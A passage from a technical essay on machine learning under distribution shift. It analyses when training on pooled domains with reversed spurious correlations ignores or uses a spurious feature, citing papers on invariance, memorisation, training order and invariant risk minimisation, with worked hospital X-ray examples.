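To prove this, we write the classifier's average score for a sick patient as I + J_e, where I comes from the invariant features and J_e from the spurious ones, and let N be the standard deviation of the score. The accuracy in domain e is Φ((I + J_e)/N), and after the reversal it is Φ((I − J_e)/N). For any linear classifier, I/N ≤ k/r. An accuracy of Φ(2k/r) therefore requires I + J_e to be at least 2I, so J_e must be at least I. After the reversal, I − J_e is then zero or negative, so the accuracy is at most 50%.

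In the example with X2 and X3, I is 2, J_e is 2.5 in both hospitals, and N is 3, which gives the 93% accuracy in training and the 43% after reversal. Because r is small, the theorem's threshold is practically 100%, so the theorem doesn't cover this classifier. The argument in its proof still applies, though, because it requires only that the accuracy exceed Φ(2I/N), which is 91%.

Chen and colleagues present the theorem as a lower bound for ERM with no more domains than spurious dimensions. They argue that ERM will plausibly meet the accuracy condition when the invariant features are a small part of the input, because k is then small and the threshold is only slightly above 50%. However, the proof doesn't use the number of domains or show that ERM reaches the threshold. If the spurious coefficients average to zero, J_e also averages to zero, so it cannot be positive in every domain. Every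 linear classifier then has accuracy of at most Φ(k/r) in at least one training domain and fails the condition.

Random reversals in a few domains don't produce that balance. In an experiment with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, Chen and colleagues drew the spurious means from a normal distribution centred on zero. They used 3 to 15 domains with 1,000 examples each. Their method had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains, and ERM and IRM needed many more domains than the methods that match feature distributions.

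## Nonlinear models and models that can tell the domains apart

A linear model gives X2 the same weight for every example, so if X2 helps in one hospital and misleads in the other, the best single weight may be zero. A neural network can add X2 for some examples and subtract it for others. Whether the two effects still cancel depends on whether the input contains any information about which sign is right for a given example.

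### The best predictor of any shape

Suppose the two domains in the linear Gaussian model have coefficients +s and −s and contribute equal shares of the data. Under squared loss, the best predictor of any form is the mean of Y given X1 and X2 in the pooled data.

The first step is to estimate how likely each domain is from X1 and X2. Given X1, X2 equals s·w·X1 plus noise in A and −s·w·X1 plus noise in B. The noise is normal with variance u = s²σ² + τ² in both domains. Comparing the two densities of X2 gives log-odds of 2·s·w·X1·X2/u in favour of A. The probability of A minus the probability of B is therefore tanh(s·w·X1·X2/u), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

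The second step is to average the two per-domain optima using these probabilities. They agree on the X1 term and differ only in the sign of the X2 term, so the result is

[w·τ²·X1 + s·σ²·X2·tanh(s·w·X1·X2/u)] / u.

With w, s and all the variances equal to 1, this becomes

[X1 + X2·tanh(X1·X2/2)] / 2.

X1 is evidence of the sign of Y, so if X2 has the same sign as X1, the example probably comes from A, and if not, from B. Knowing the probable domain makes X2 useful again. For X1 = 2 and X2 = 3, the probability of A is 99.8% and the prediction is 2.49. For X1 = 2 and X2 = −3, the example almost certainly comes from B, and the prediction is again 2.49. If X1 is only 0.1, the domain is hard to infer, and the prediction for X2 = 3 falls to 0.27.

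The same weight appears in mixtures of regressions, where each data point follows one of two lines with opposite slopes, but which line is not recorded. Here, each line is the relation between X1 and X2 in one of the two hospitals. *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* (2018) analyses an algorithm that estimates the slope by weighting each point by a tanh of this form.

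This predictor has a pooled error of about 0.82, computed by numerical integration, compared with 1 for the best linear predictor on the pooled data and 0.5 for the best predictor given the domain. If τ² is 0.1, these errors are about 0.57, 1 and 0.09. So the regression model gives X2 zero weight partly because it is restricted to linear predictors, and a flexible enough model trained on enough of the same pooled data would use X2.

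Adding the column X1·X2² to the regression is enough to prevent the cancellation. Its covariance with the noise ε is 2 in both domains, because squaring X2 removes the sign of the coefficient, so the regression will give it some weight.

The new predictor gives the same output for X2 and −X2, so its error in a new domain depends on the size of the coefficient but not its sign. The table shows the error when everything else stays at 1.

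| Size of the coefficient in the new domain | Best unrestricted pooled predictor | Pooled linear optimum | Best possible there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (as in A and B) | 0.82 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 1 | 0.04 |

The unrestricted predictor handles another reversal without any loss, which A's own optimum could not. But it relies on X2 being the label times plus or minus 1, so it overshoots badly when the true factor is 5. It therefore lacks the linear model's guarantee, which holds for every size of coefficient.

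### When even an unrestricted model ignores the feature

In the bell-curve classification model, where the label is +1 or −1, mirror-image domains cancel for every kind of model. In the pooled data, half of the X2 values centre on +s and half on −s among both sick and healthy patients, so X2 has the same distribution in both groups. X2 is also independent of X1 in the pooled data, so no function of the two features can use X2 to predict the label any better.

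The regression differs because Y varies in size. A large Y of either sign produces a large X2 of either sign, so a model can estimate the size of Y from the size of X2 and the sign of Y from X1. In the classification model every label has size 1, so estimating the label's size from X2 doesn't help.

The general condition for pooled training with squared loss to ignore X2 is that, in the pooled data, the mean of Y given X1 and X2 is the same as its mean given X1 alone. For a yes-or-no label, this is *conditional independence*, meaning that X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) show that the label in their model still depends on the spurious feature once the invariant one is known, and conclude that ERM will rely on the spurious feature.

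This is much stricter than the condition for linear models. Least squares needs the error of the invariant predictor to be uncorrelated with X2, which is a single equation, while an unrestricted model needs it to be uncorrelated with every function of X1 and X2.

In classification too, a linear model can ignore X2 while a nonlinear model uses it. Suppose a quarter of the data comes from a domain with a coefficient of 3 and the rest from a domain with a coefficient of −1, and X2's noise variance is 1. The weighted mean of the coefficients is zero, so pooled logistic regression ignores X2. But an X2 value of 3 is typical of sick patients in the first domain, and a value of 1 is typical of healthy patients in the second. Based on X2 alone, a patient with the first value has a 71% chance of being sick, and a patient with the second has a 15% chance. A network could learn to read small positive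 values as healthy and large ones as sick. An unrestricted model would ignore X2 in this setup only if the distribution of coefficients, weighted by each domain's share of the data, were symmetric about zero.

The scanner mark in the two-hospital table meets the stricter condition, so a network given only the shadow and the mark would also base its predictions on the shadow.

### Adding a domain cue

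Real X-rays have features besides the shadow and the mark. Suppose each image also has a style that differs between the hospitals, and let X3 = +1 for A's style and −1 for B's. The style alone carries no information about the label.

A linear model gains nothing from X3, which is +1 in hospital A and −1 in hospital B. In the regression example, X3 is uncorrelated with X1, X2 and Y over the pooled data, so its weight is zero and the weights on X1 and X2 stay at 1 and 0. The product X3·X2 would help, but a linear combination of X1, X2 and X3 cannot produce it. The product equals +X2 in A and −X2 in B, which is Y plus noise in both hospitals, so it is a spurious feature whose correlation with Y no longer reverses.

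A small network can. Its hidden units typically compute relu(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If X2 always lies between −M and M, then

X3·X2 = relu(M·X3 + X2) − relu(M·X3 − X2) − X2.

The first two terms sum to 2·X2 in A and are both zero in B. Two hidden units and a direct connection from X2 are therefore enough to reach the optimum for each hospital, with an error of 0.5 in both. Pooled ERM selects this network over the invariant predictor because the network's average loss is half as large.

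The model combines an imperfect cue about the domain with the evidence from X1 and X2. If the style gives log-odds of ℓ in favour of A, the earlier formula still applies with ℓ/2 added inside the tanh. As ℓ grows, the prediction approaches the optimal prediction for A.

Real images often contain near-perfect cues to their domain. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the source hospital of almost every X-ray. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, found that a network could infer the domain almost perfectly from a single picture in PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trained on such data without domain labels can still infer the domain from the image.

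Telling the domains apart helps at the two training hospitals. But at a third hospital that has the same scanners as A and uses the marks as B does, the network applies A's rule where B's relation holds. Its error there is 3.5, against 1 for the invariant predictor. As in the earlier choice between A's optimum and the pooled one, trusting a familiar style lowers the average error only if the familiar coefficient accompanies it in more than five out of six cases.

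### The case for using context

Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, argue that a model often shouldn't ignore a spurious feature entirely, because the feature can be useful in some contexts. In their example, a self-driving car sees the car in the next lane brake. At a pedestrian crossing, the braking may be the only sign of a person hidden from view, and the self-driving car should stop. Elsewhere, the other car may just be turning off, and braking suddenly could cause a rear-end collision.

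Their theoretical model is close to the one here. It has an invariant feature, a second feature whose sign reverses between two contexts, and a third that reveals the context. The second feature is less noisy in the first context. They prove that, as the share of the first context approaches 100%, a linear ERM classifier does worse than chance in the second context. Linear methods that enforce invariance or minimise the worst error across contexts ignore the second feature, so they lose accuracy in the first context.

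Their result for ERM concerns very unequal shares. At equal shares, the loss has zero slope where the weight on the second feature is zero, by the same calculation as for logistic regression. Linear ERM would then make the same choice as the invariant method and share its shortcoming of ignoring evidence that is very good in one of the contexts.

Ghosal and colleagues' own method uses human annotations. For a small part of the training data, people mark which features a good predictor should rely on. A first model learns to predict these annotations from the input, and a second makes the final prediction from the features that the first selects. They tested it in several settings, two of which show how much the context matters:

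- In a collection of pictures of birds, the background usually matches the species but sometimes misleads. The team blurred and cropped 5% of the birds, so that the background was the better evidence for those pictures. In the worst group of pictures, ERM was right 67% of the time. A standard method for protecting the worst group, without information about the blurring, did worse, at 60%. Their method reached 73% with annotations for a tenth of the data.
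- In a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the team added noise to the speed reading on part of the track. There the car's previous action helps show which way it is heading, but elsewhere it tempts an imitating model to repeat itself. The average score was −194 when the model always saw the previous action, −170 when it never did, and −140 with their method. Higher is better.

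They also trained networks with 512 hidden units on their theoretical model. These networks could represent a predictor that is optimal in both contexts, but ERM still did poorly with limited data. A network may thus fail to learn to use an available domain cue. In the mirror-image case, that failure would leave it closer to the invariant predictor than the large-sample calculation suggests.

### Inferring the domain from other examples

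If a single input doesn't clearly indicate which hospital it came from, a batch of inputs from the same hospital may, even without diagnoses. In the two-hospital table, the mark agrees with the shadow in 65% of patients in A and 35% in B. A few dozen X-rays from one hospital are therefore enough to guess which way to read the mark there.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) builds on this idea. Its method uses the stable features to provisionally label examples from the new domain, then uses those labels to learn how to weigh the unstable features. In the hospital example, this would also work for a hospital where the mark's reliability differs from any seen in training. If errors from the shadow and the mark are independent, how often the two agree determines how reliable the mark is.

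Gupta and colleagues generalise the idea with in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on sequences of examples that each come from a single domain. The model predicts each label from the current input and the earlier inputs from the same domain, but not their labels. The team compares this to a language model using the start of a prompt to infer what kind of answer the user wants. ICRM is not strictly pooled ERM, because it needs domain labels to build the training sequences.

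They motivate it with a linear example in which the label depends on x1 and on the domain's *average* of x2:

y = α·x1 + β·(mean of x2 in the domain) + noise.

Within any domain that average is a constant, so the individual values of x2 add nothing once x1 is known. Pooled least squares uses them anyway, because they are correlated with the average across domains. If x1 and x2 are also correlated within domains, the weight on x1 is wrong too. With α and β at 1, a within-domain covariance of 0.5 and all the variances at 1, including that of the domain averages, their formulas give weights of 0.71 on x1 and 0.57 on x2. A model that also receives the domain average as an input gives x1 and the average weights of 1 each, and x2 a weight of 0. This is the reverse of cancellation, since pooling gives weight to a feature that is useless in every domain.

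In the mirror-image regression, context has the opposite effect and makes X2 useful again. With all parameters at 1, each earlier unlabelled example adds its product X1·X2 to the log-odds in favour of A. In A, these products average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. After 25 examples, their sum is typically between 15 and 35, which makes the domain almost certain. The error falls from 0.82 with no context towards 0.5.

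Gupta and colleagues prove the general version of this. If the context eventually determines everything relevant about the domain as it grows, ICRM's loss converges to that of a model that is given the domain. This loss is lower than pooled training's if the domain provides information about the label that the input doesn't. With no context, ICRM makes the same predictions as pooled ERM.

For new domains, they prove only that a suitable context-based algorithm exists, in a model where each class follows a bell curve. The algorithm finds the two clusters in the unlabelled data, then labels them by comparing them with the training domains. The labels are correct if the new domain is closer to one of the training domains than to any label-swapped copy of one. If it is closer to a swapped copy, the algorithm swaps the two diagnoses.

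The experiments support the idea more strongly on some datasets than on others. On handwritten characters, with each writer as a domain, ERM's accuracy for new writers was 79.3%. ICRM scored 78.7% without context and 87.2% after seeing 25 other characters by the same writer. Training ICRM on sequences that mixed writers reduced the 25-character score to 81.1%, so most of the gain came from learning about the writer. On tumour images from several hospitals, ICRM scored about 91% and ERM 69%. Identifying the hospital cannot explain that gain, because ICRM did slightly better with no context than with 25 images, and training on mixed sequences made no difference. These tests don't isolate a feature whose correlation reverses between training domains.

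Gupta and colleagues themselves warn that in-context learners might adapt to "toxic spurious correlations" that predict well in certain domains. A model that learns from context how to read the scanner mark relies on the mark, so in that sense it is less like the invariant predictor than pooled linear regression is.

### What unlabelled context cannot reveal

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) describes in-context learning as domain generalisation, in which a model maps the distribution of its context to a rule for answering queries. *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Yan and Guo, 2025) adapts a trained image model to a new domain using summaries such as the average features of a small batch. In the mirror-image regression, X1 and X2 average zero in both domains, so average features would help only if the network had already learned a feature like X1·X2.

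Müller and colleagues give two requirements for a batch to be useful. The batch must provide information about the domain that the single input does not, and the domain must provide information about the label that the input does not. PACS does not meet the first requirement, and as expected, their context-aware model had no advantage there.

They also propose a safeguard for new domains, using the ordinary predictor when a batch looks familiar and an invariant one when it does not. On the coloured digits, where the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test domain, the ordinary predictor scored 84.6% in familiar domains and 10.2% in the new one. Choosing between the two predictors based on a batch gave 84.1% in familiar domains and 73.1% in the new one. Choosing based on single images gave only 14.0% in the new domain, because one image was not enough to show that anything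 had changed. The experiment assumes that an invariant model is already available, so that model has to come from something other than the context.

Adapting to an unfamiliar domain instead of falling back can produce much larger errors. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) compares two ways of using a summary of the unlabelled data. A flexible model lets every weight in a linear model change with the summary, while a restricted model keeps the underlying weights fixed and only chooses which features to use, or how strongly. The flexible model did best at predicting bike rentals, with each day treated as a domain. Its error was 30.4, against 33.8 for the restricted model and 35.1 for ordinary pooled regression. But when the task was to predict incomes across US states from a fixed summary, the flexible model had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, whose data looked unlike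 any training state's, against 0.78 for pooled regression.

Even unlimited context fails if two domains have the same inputs but different relations between the inputs and the label. Zuo and Wang give an example in which extra noise in a hidden cause changes the unlabelled data in the same way as extra noise in its measured proxy. Noise in the cause makes the proxy more useful, while noise in the proxy makes it less useful, so no rule based on unlabelled data can choose correctly in both cases.

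The same can happen with the scanner mark. In Hospital A with all parameters at 1, X2 = X1 + ε + η. Suppose a new hospital has X2 = X1 − ε + η. The joint distribution of X1 and X2 is the same in both hospitals because ε is symmetric around zero. A model that infers the domain from context will therefore identify the new hospital as A with certainty and apply A's optimal predictor, which has an error of 2.5 there, compared with 1 for the invariant predictor.

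## Finite data, very large models and the order of training

When the domains are mirror images, the pooled optimum gives the spurious feature zero weight, but this result assumes unlimited data. Actual training uses a finite sample, often has more weights than examples, and takes a limited number of steps in some order. Any of these can give the spurious feature a nonzero weight. The order of training can also remove a feature that pooled training would keep.

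### Sampling error

Take the regression example with w, s and all the variances equal to 1, and suppose there are n patients, half from each hospital. The pooled weight on X2 is then roughly the sample average of X2·ε divided by 3, the variance of X2. In Hospital A, X2·ε equals X1·ε + ε² + η·ε, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In B the first two terms change sign, so the mean is −1, but the variance is still 4. The means cancel and the variances do not. The estimated weight therefore scatters around zero with a standard error of

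√(4/n) / 3 ≈ 0.67/√n,

or 0.021 for 1,000 patients.

The usual least-squares formula gives a smaller standard error, √(1/(3n)), or 0.018 for 1,000 patients. It divides the variance of the errors by n times the variance of the feature and takes the square root, which assumes that the size of the error is unrelated to the features. Here X2 contains ε, so patients with large errors also tend to have large values of X2, which gives them more influence on the fit. As a result, a test based on this formula that should wrongly report a nonzero weight 5% of the time does so about 9% of the time. The "robust" formula, which drops the assumption, gives 0.75/√n. This is slightly too large if the patients are split exactly in half between the hospitals, but it is right if each patient's hospital is decided by a coin flip, because the split then varies from sample to sample.

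More data shrinks this scatter but not the bias from an uneven split. A 60 to 40 split gives X2 a weight of 0.07, and the standard error falls to that size with about 100 patients. A 53 to 47 split gives a weight of 0.02, which is hard to tell from chance with 1,000 patients.

A weight of 0.021 is usually harmless. In a new domain with a coefficient of −5, it raises the error from 1 to 1.23, but a weight of −0.021 would lower it to 0.81. Averaged over many samples, the error rises by only about 0.02.

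This calculation has two weights and many examples. Adding 500 features of pure noise to a regression on 1,000 patients roughly doubles the expected error on new patients. When there are more features than patients, least squares has no unique solution.

### Models that fit every example

A model with more weights than examples can usually fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this *interpolation*. Interpolation undermines the averaging argument, in which a weight on the mark helps in Hospital A and does equal harm in B. If the model can memorise B's patients by details unique to each image, it can fit their labels despite that weight, and the harm no longer adds to the training loss.

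The strongest result on this comes from *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022), which studies a high-dimensional version of the bell-curve classification model. Each input is the label times an invariant direction, plus the label times θ times a spurious direction, plus noise. The two directions are perpendicular and unknown, and θ differs between the two training domains. A classifier's *robust error* is its worst error over all θ between −1 and 1. A classifier separates the training data with a margin if every training example lies on the correct side of its boundary and at least a minimum distance from it. *Malign Overfitting* proves that, for some settings of the model, any learned classifier that separates the training data with a margin, however small, almost certainly has a robust error of at least 50%. This holds even if the learner knows which domain each example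 came from.

An invariant classifier that separates the data exists in these settings, but no algorithm can find it from the sample. A classifier built from the data is a weighted sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. In very high dimensions, any two examples are nearly perpendicular, so the classifier can put an example safely on the correct side only by giving it a positive weight. If θ is 1 in the first domain and 0 in the second, every example from the first domain then adds to the classifier's spurious component, and no example from the second subtracts from it.

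With θ = −1 in the second domain, its examples do subtract. The theorem accordingly excludes this case when the domains are of similar size. It sets θ to 1 in the first domain and requires that in the second

θ₂ > −N₁γ / √(288·N₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples and γ is the margin, which can be at most 1/(4√(N₁ + N₂)). For domains of equal size, the bound is about −0.01 at best. The theorem covers θ₂ = −1 only if the second domain has less than about 1/4,600 as many examples as the first.

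For equal mirror-image domains, the conclusion itself is false, because a classifier can interpolate and still be almost invariant, without any domain labels. One such classifier averages all the examples multiplied by their labels. The spurious parts cancel in that average, apart from noise. Wald and colleagues show that this classifier separates the training data with a margin when the signals are weak, the dimension is high enough and the first domain's spurious total is at least as large as the second's. Equal mirror-image domains just meet the last condition. But if the spurious signal is much stronger than the invariant one, even a small difference in the domains' sizes leaves a spurious component that outweighs the invariant component.

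For the cases where interpolation does fail, the team proposes a two-stage remedy that uses domain labels:

1. Split each domain's data in half, and use the first halves to build a separate classifier for each domain.
2. Use the other halves to choose how to combine the two classifiers, under the constraint that sick patients get the same average score in both domains.

The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise anything. With unlimited data, the constraint requires v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, where v₁ and v₂ are the weights on the two classifiers. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the method discards the first domain's classifier. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, it weights the two classifiers equally, which for equal domains gives the plain average again.

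In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, methods that penalise differences between domains did better than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and their robust accuracy fell to ERM's level. The two-stage method stayed accurate. The simulations used θ₂ = 0 and then θ₂ = −1/2. The correlation reverses in the second run, but because the second domain has so few examples, the average of θ falls only from 0.89 to 0.83, so this run provides little evidence about cancellation.

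### Label noise and memorisation

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, study how wrong labels affect a model that can memorise. Their model is a linear classifier with a few invariant features, a few spurious ones and thousands of irrelevant ones that it can use to memorise examples. Gradient descent here tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising each example makes the weights larger.

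Counting the memorised examples explains their main theorem. Let γ now be the share of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the true label, and let η be the share of labels that someone has flipped at random. A classifier that relies on the invariant features must memorise the share η. A classifier that relies on the spurious ones must memorise (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη. The difference is

(1 − γ)(1 − 2η),

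which is the extra cost of the spurious solution. If the invariant features need larger weights than the spurious ones, by more than this cost, the spurious solution is the smaller of the two.

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the spurious solution has to memorise 10 more examples than the invariant one if the labels are clean, but only 5 more if a quarter of the labels are wrong. Qiao and Low ran a simulation with the same number of examples and the same γ. When the labels were clean, ERM was almost perfect on the examples where the spurious feature is misleading, but it got steadily worse on them as label noise increased.

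The theorem assumes that γ is above one half, but the same count works at exactly one half, where opposite correlations cancel. The spurious solution must then memorise 500 more examples when the labels are clean and 250 more when a quarter of the labels are wrong. Noise still halves the number of extra examples, but that number is far higher to begin with.

On real image collections, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that methods resistant to label noise beat ERM. One hypothesis they offer to explain this is that when several domains each have their own spurious correlations, these may together be harder to learn than the invariant features, so more domains would help even ERM. This can fail when unstable features combine into a simple, stable one, as in the earlier example with X2 + X3.

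Later work separated memorisation from label noise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) trains a classifier on data with an easily learned spurious feature, with and without noise features specific to each example. ERM generalises well without the noise features but fails with them, in the same way as Puli and colleagues' classifier. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) relates how much a regression relies on a spurious feature to that feature's simplicity and the strength of its correlation with the core feature. The paper measures simplicity by how strongly the spurious input varies along its main direction.

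### Two skews in the training data

Training can also fail when the labels are clean and the invariant feature always predicts them correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this failure to two separate causes, which they call skews.

The *geometric skew* arises because separating more examples requires larger weights, presumably because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Suppose the mark agrees with the diagnosis for most patients. A classifier can use the mark for them and the shadow only to correct the minority, who require only small weights because they are few. This can take smaller weights overall than using the shadow for everyone. Let r be the size of the weights on the shadow needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all patients. If the mark is recorded as ±1, the widest-margin classifier gives it a weight between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. A small minority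 makes r small, which forces a large weight on the mark.

The *statistical skew* comes from gradient descent itself. At the start, every example has about the same influence, so the first steps move the weight on the mark in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of patients for whom the mark is right. Later steps would remove this weight, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the mark's contribution relative to the shadow's declines only as 1/log(t), where t is training time.

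An exact reversal removes the statistical skew, because p is one half and the first push is zero. Its effect on the geometric skew depends on how many different patients are in each group. If both groups are large and similar, neither direction systematically gives a wider margin, and only chance differences remain. But suppose Hospital A sends 1,000 X-rays and B sends 100, and each of B's images is repeated so that it appears ten times. The average correlation is now zero, yet only 100 distinct patients contradict A's rule. Copying doesn't change the geometry, so the widest-margin classifier still relies on the mark.

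Nagarajan and colleagues used this property of copies to isolate the statistical skew. Their control dataset contained every image twice, once with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and once with one that contradicted it, so it was a mirror-image case with r exactly 1. They then duplicated the agreeing half until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. On both handwritten digits and small photographs, networks trained on the unbalanced version were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, although both versions contained the same distinct images.

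Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that ERM on a small convolutional network learns the invariant and spurious features at the same time, and learns the spurious one faster if it agrees with the label more often, on average, than the invariant one does. Their theorem assumes that the spurious feature agrees with the label more than half the time in both domains. In their linear case, however, the first push towards the spurious feature is proportional to 1 − β₁ − β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the shares of examples in each domain where that feature contradicts the label, so the push is zero when the shares are 20% and 80%.

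### One domain after another

All of this assumes that each training step draws on both domains. If a network trains on all of hospital A's data and then all of hospital B's, the averaging never happens.

In the regression example, training on A to convergence gives weights of (0.5, 0.5). If training then continues on B alone, using gradient descent on half the mean squared error with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.6, 0.2) after one step and (0.66, 0) after two. The spurious weight then continues past zero. After 50 steps the weights are (0.52, −0.49), close to B's optimum of (0.5, −0.5), which has an error of 3.5 in A. Training on B first and then on A ends near (0.5, 0.5).

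Switching between the domains helps only if the turns are short. The table shows the weights that training settles into at the end of each turn on B, with unlimited data in both domains.

| Steps in each domain before switching | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | −0.06 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.81 | −0.36 | 2.30 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.52 | −0.49 | 3.42 | 0.50 |

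When training switches domains after every step, the weight on X2 swings between about +0.06 and −0.06, and smaller step sizes reduce the swing. When training spends many steps on one domain before switching, it overwrites what the model learned from the other.

Researchers in *continual learning*, where a model learns tasks in sequence, call this forgetting. In experiments in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a model forgot its first task more when the last task was less similar to it. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that forgetting in linear regression shrinks at a guaranteed rate when tasks recur in random order, but it assumes that one set of weights fits every task. That assumption fails here because no single set of weights is optimal for both A and B, so repeating them cannot remove the conflict. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025)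 analyses which orders work best, but with two mirror-image domains either order gives the same final error.

### When single-domain batches remove a feature

Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, found a setting where drawing each batch from a single domain works better than pooling. Their problem is *matrix sensing*, in which a model must recover a hidden matrix from measurements that are weighted sums of its entries. In domain e, a measurement X gives

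y = ⟨X, A*⟩ + ⟨X, A_e⟩,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A* is the same in every domain. A_e is the spurious part, whose strength changes from domain to domain, possibly in sign. The model's estimate is U·Uᵀ, a matrix times its own transpose, and U starts very close to zero. The same mathematics describes a two-layer network whose hidden units square their inputs.

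Suppose there is one invariant direction of strength 1 and one spurious direction whose strength s_e depends on the domain. While U is small, a step of size h multiplies its invariant component by 1 + h and its spurious component by 1 + h·s_e. If h is 0.05 and s_e is 9 in one domain and −7 in the other, the average of s_e is 1, so a pooled batch multiplies both components by 1.05 at each step. Batches that alternate between the two domains multiply the spurious component by 1.45 and 0.65 in turn. Since 1.45 × 0.65 ≈ 0.94, the spurious component shrinks by about 6% every two steps, even though its average strength is positive.

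Xu and colleagues prove that with random single-domain batches, enough variation between domains and a suitable step size, the estimate approaches A* by the end of a limited run. They also prove that pooled stochastic gradient descent recovers A* plus the average spurious part when that average is not zero. If the average is zero, the best pooled solution is also A*, which agrees with the cancellation condition. Single-domain batches therefore make a difference when the reversal is incomplete.

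The theorem allows no step size unless the spurious strength can exceed about 1,500 times the invariant one, but the simulations show the effect at ordinary strengths. They used 100 × 100 matrices, 8,000 measurements per batch, a step size of 0.05 and two equally likely spurious strengths, 1 − M and 1 + M. When M was small, the model learned both the invariant and the spurious part. The spurious part dropped out from about M = 5, where the strengths are −4 and 6. By the multiplication above, it should start to shrink at M = √(1 + 2/h), where h is the step size, or 6.4 here. Just below that value it still grows, but so slowly that a short run may not show it. The formula also explains why small steps fail to remove the spurious part, since at a step size of 0.01, M would have to exceed 14. In another simulation, with an average spurious strength of 0.5, pooled training learned both parts alike.

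In the linear regression, by contrast, single-domain steps only made the weight on X2 swing. A step on domain A pushes that weight upwards even if it is zero, whereas in the matrix model the push is proportional to the component's current size, so a component near zero barely moves. A matrix of the form U·Uᵀ also cannot represent a negative strength, so a batch from the reversed domain can only shrink the spurious part, not build up its opposite. Xu and colleagues describe a way to extend the model to negative signals.

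This is no longer strictly pooled ERM, because it requires data sorted by domain. *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity* (2025) applies the idea outside machine learning, to populations that evolve in varied environments.

### Checks on a trained network

A spurious correlation that averages to zero in a dataset is therefore only weak evidence that a trained network will ignore the feature. The correlation should also average to zero when duplicate examples are counted once, and in the batches near the end of training. If a small reliance on the feature remains, retraining on fresh samples shows whether it comes from sampling error, which would make its sign vary between samples, or from bias, which would keep the sign the same.

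Memorisation is visible in patients for whom the mark points to the wrong diagnosis. If the network correctly diagnoses such patients in the training set but misdiagnoses new ones from the same hospitals, it has probably learned the mark and memorised the exceptions.

The choice of optimiser also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. On a synthetic task, a small network trained with gradient descent learned a linear rule, while one trained with Adam learned a nonlinear rule closer to the best possible. The paper presents this as an advantage against spurious features. With mirror-image domains it could be a disadvantage, because the best nonlinear rule may infer the hospital and use the mark.

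The most direct test is to add or remove the mark in an image, leave everything else the same, and measure how much the predicted probability changes. The results must be separated by hospital, because a network that uses the mark one way in A and the opposite way in B would show an average change of about zero.

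## Methods that compare domains, on the same data

Pooled ERM depends only on the average over the domains. A method that is given each example's domain can also use the differences between domains. To see what that adds, we can run several such methods on the linear Gaussian model, first with the reversed coefficients +1 and −1, then with +1 and +0.5, which have the same sign.

The variance of the label noise ε is now 0.5, and all other parameters stay at 1. With a variance of 1, X2 happens to look as stable as X1 for the pair +1 and +0.5.

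The table gives the weight on X2 under pooled ERM and three methods that use domain labels. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst domain. IRM searches for a representation on which the same predictor is best in every domain. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS) penalises features that correlate with the predictor's errors in some domain. The invariant predictor's weight on X2 is zero in every row.

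| Training domains | Pooled ERM | Group DRO | IRM and EILLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1, equal shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 and −1, shares 60/40 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 and −1, shares 80/20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 and −1, equal shares, four times the label noise in the second | −0.23 | −0.31 | 0 |
| +1 and +0.5, equal shares | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0 |

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues split a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w that works on those features. IRM then solves

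minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best predictor on top of Φ in every domain.

The constraint tests for invariance. If Φ keeps only X1, the best weight on it is 1 for every value of s_e, so X1 passes. If Φ keeps only X2, the best weight is 0.6 when s_e is +1, −0.6 when it is −1 and 0.55 when it is +0.5, so X2 fails with either pair of domains. Keeping both features also fails, because the best weights differ between domains. A representation that keeps nothing passes, since predicting zero is then best in every domain, but its error is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for X1, so X1 achieves the lower objective.

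Checking the constraint requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. The distance between w and the best predictor in each domain would be a poor penalty because it is discontinuous. If Φ shrinks X2 to c·X2, the best weight on it in domain A becomes 1/(3c). The penalty would therefore grow as the representation comes closer to ignoring X2, and drop to zero only when c is exactly zero.

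The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the whole prediction f by a number t and checks whether t = 1 is the best choice in each domain:

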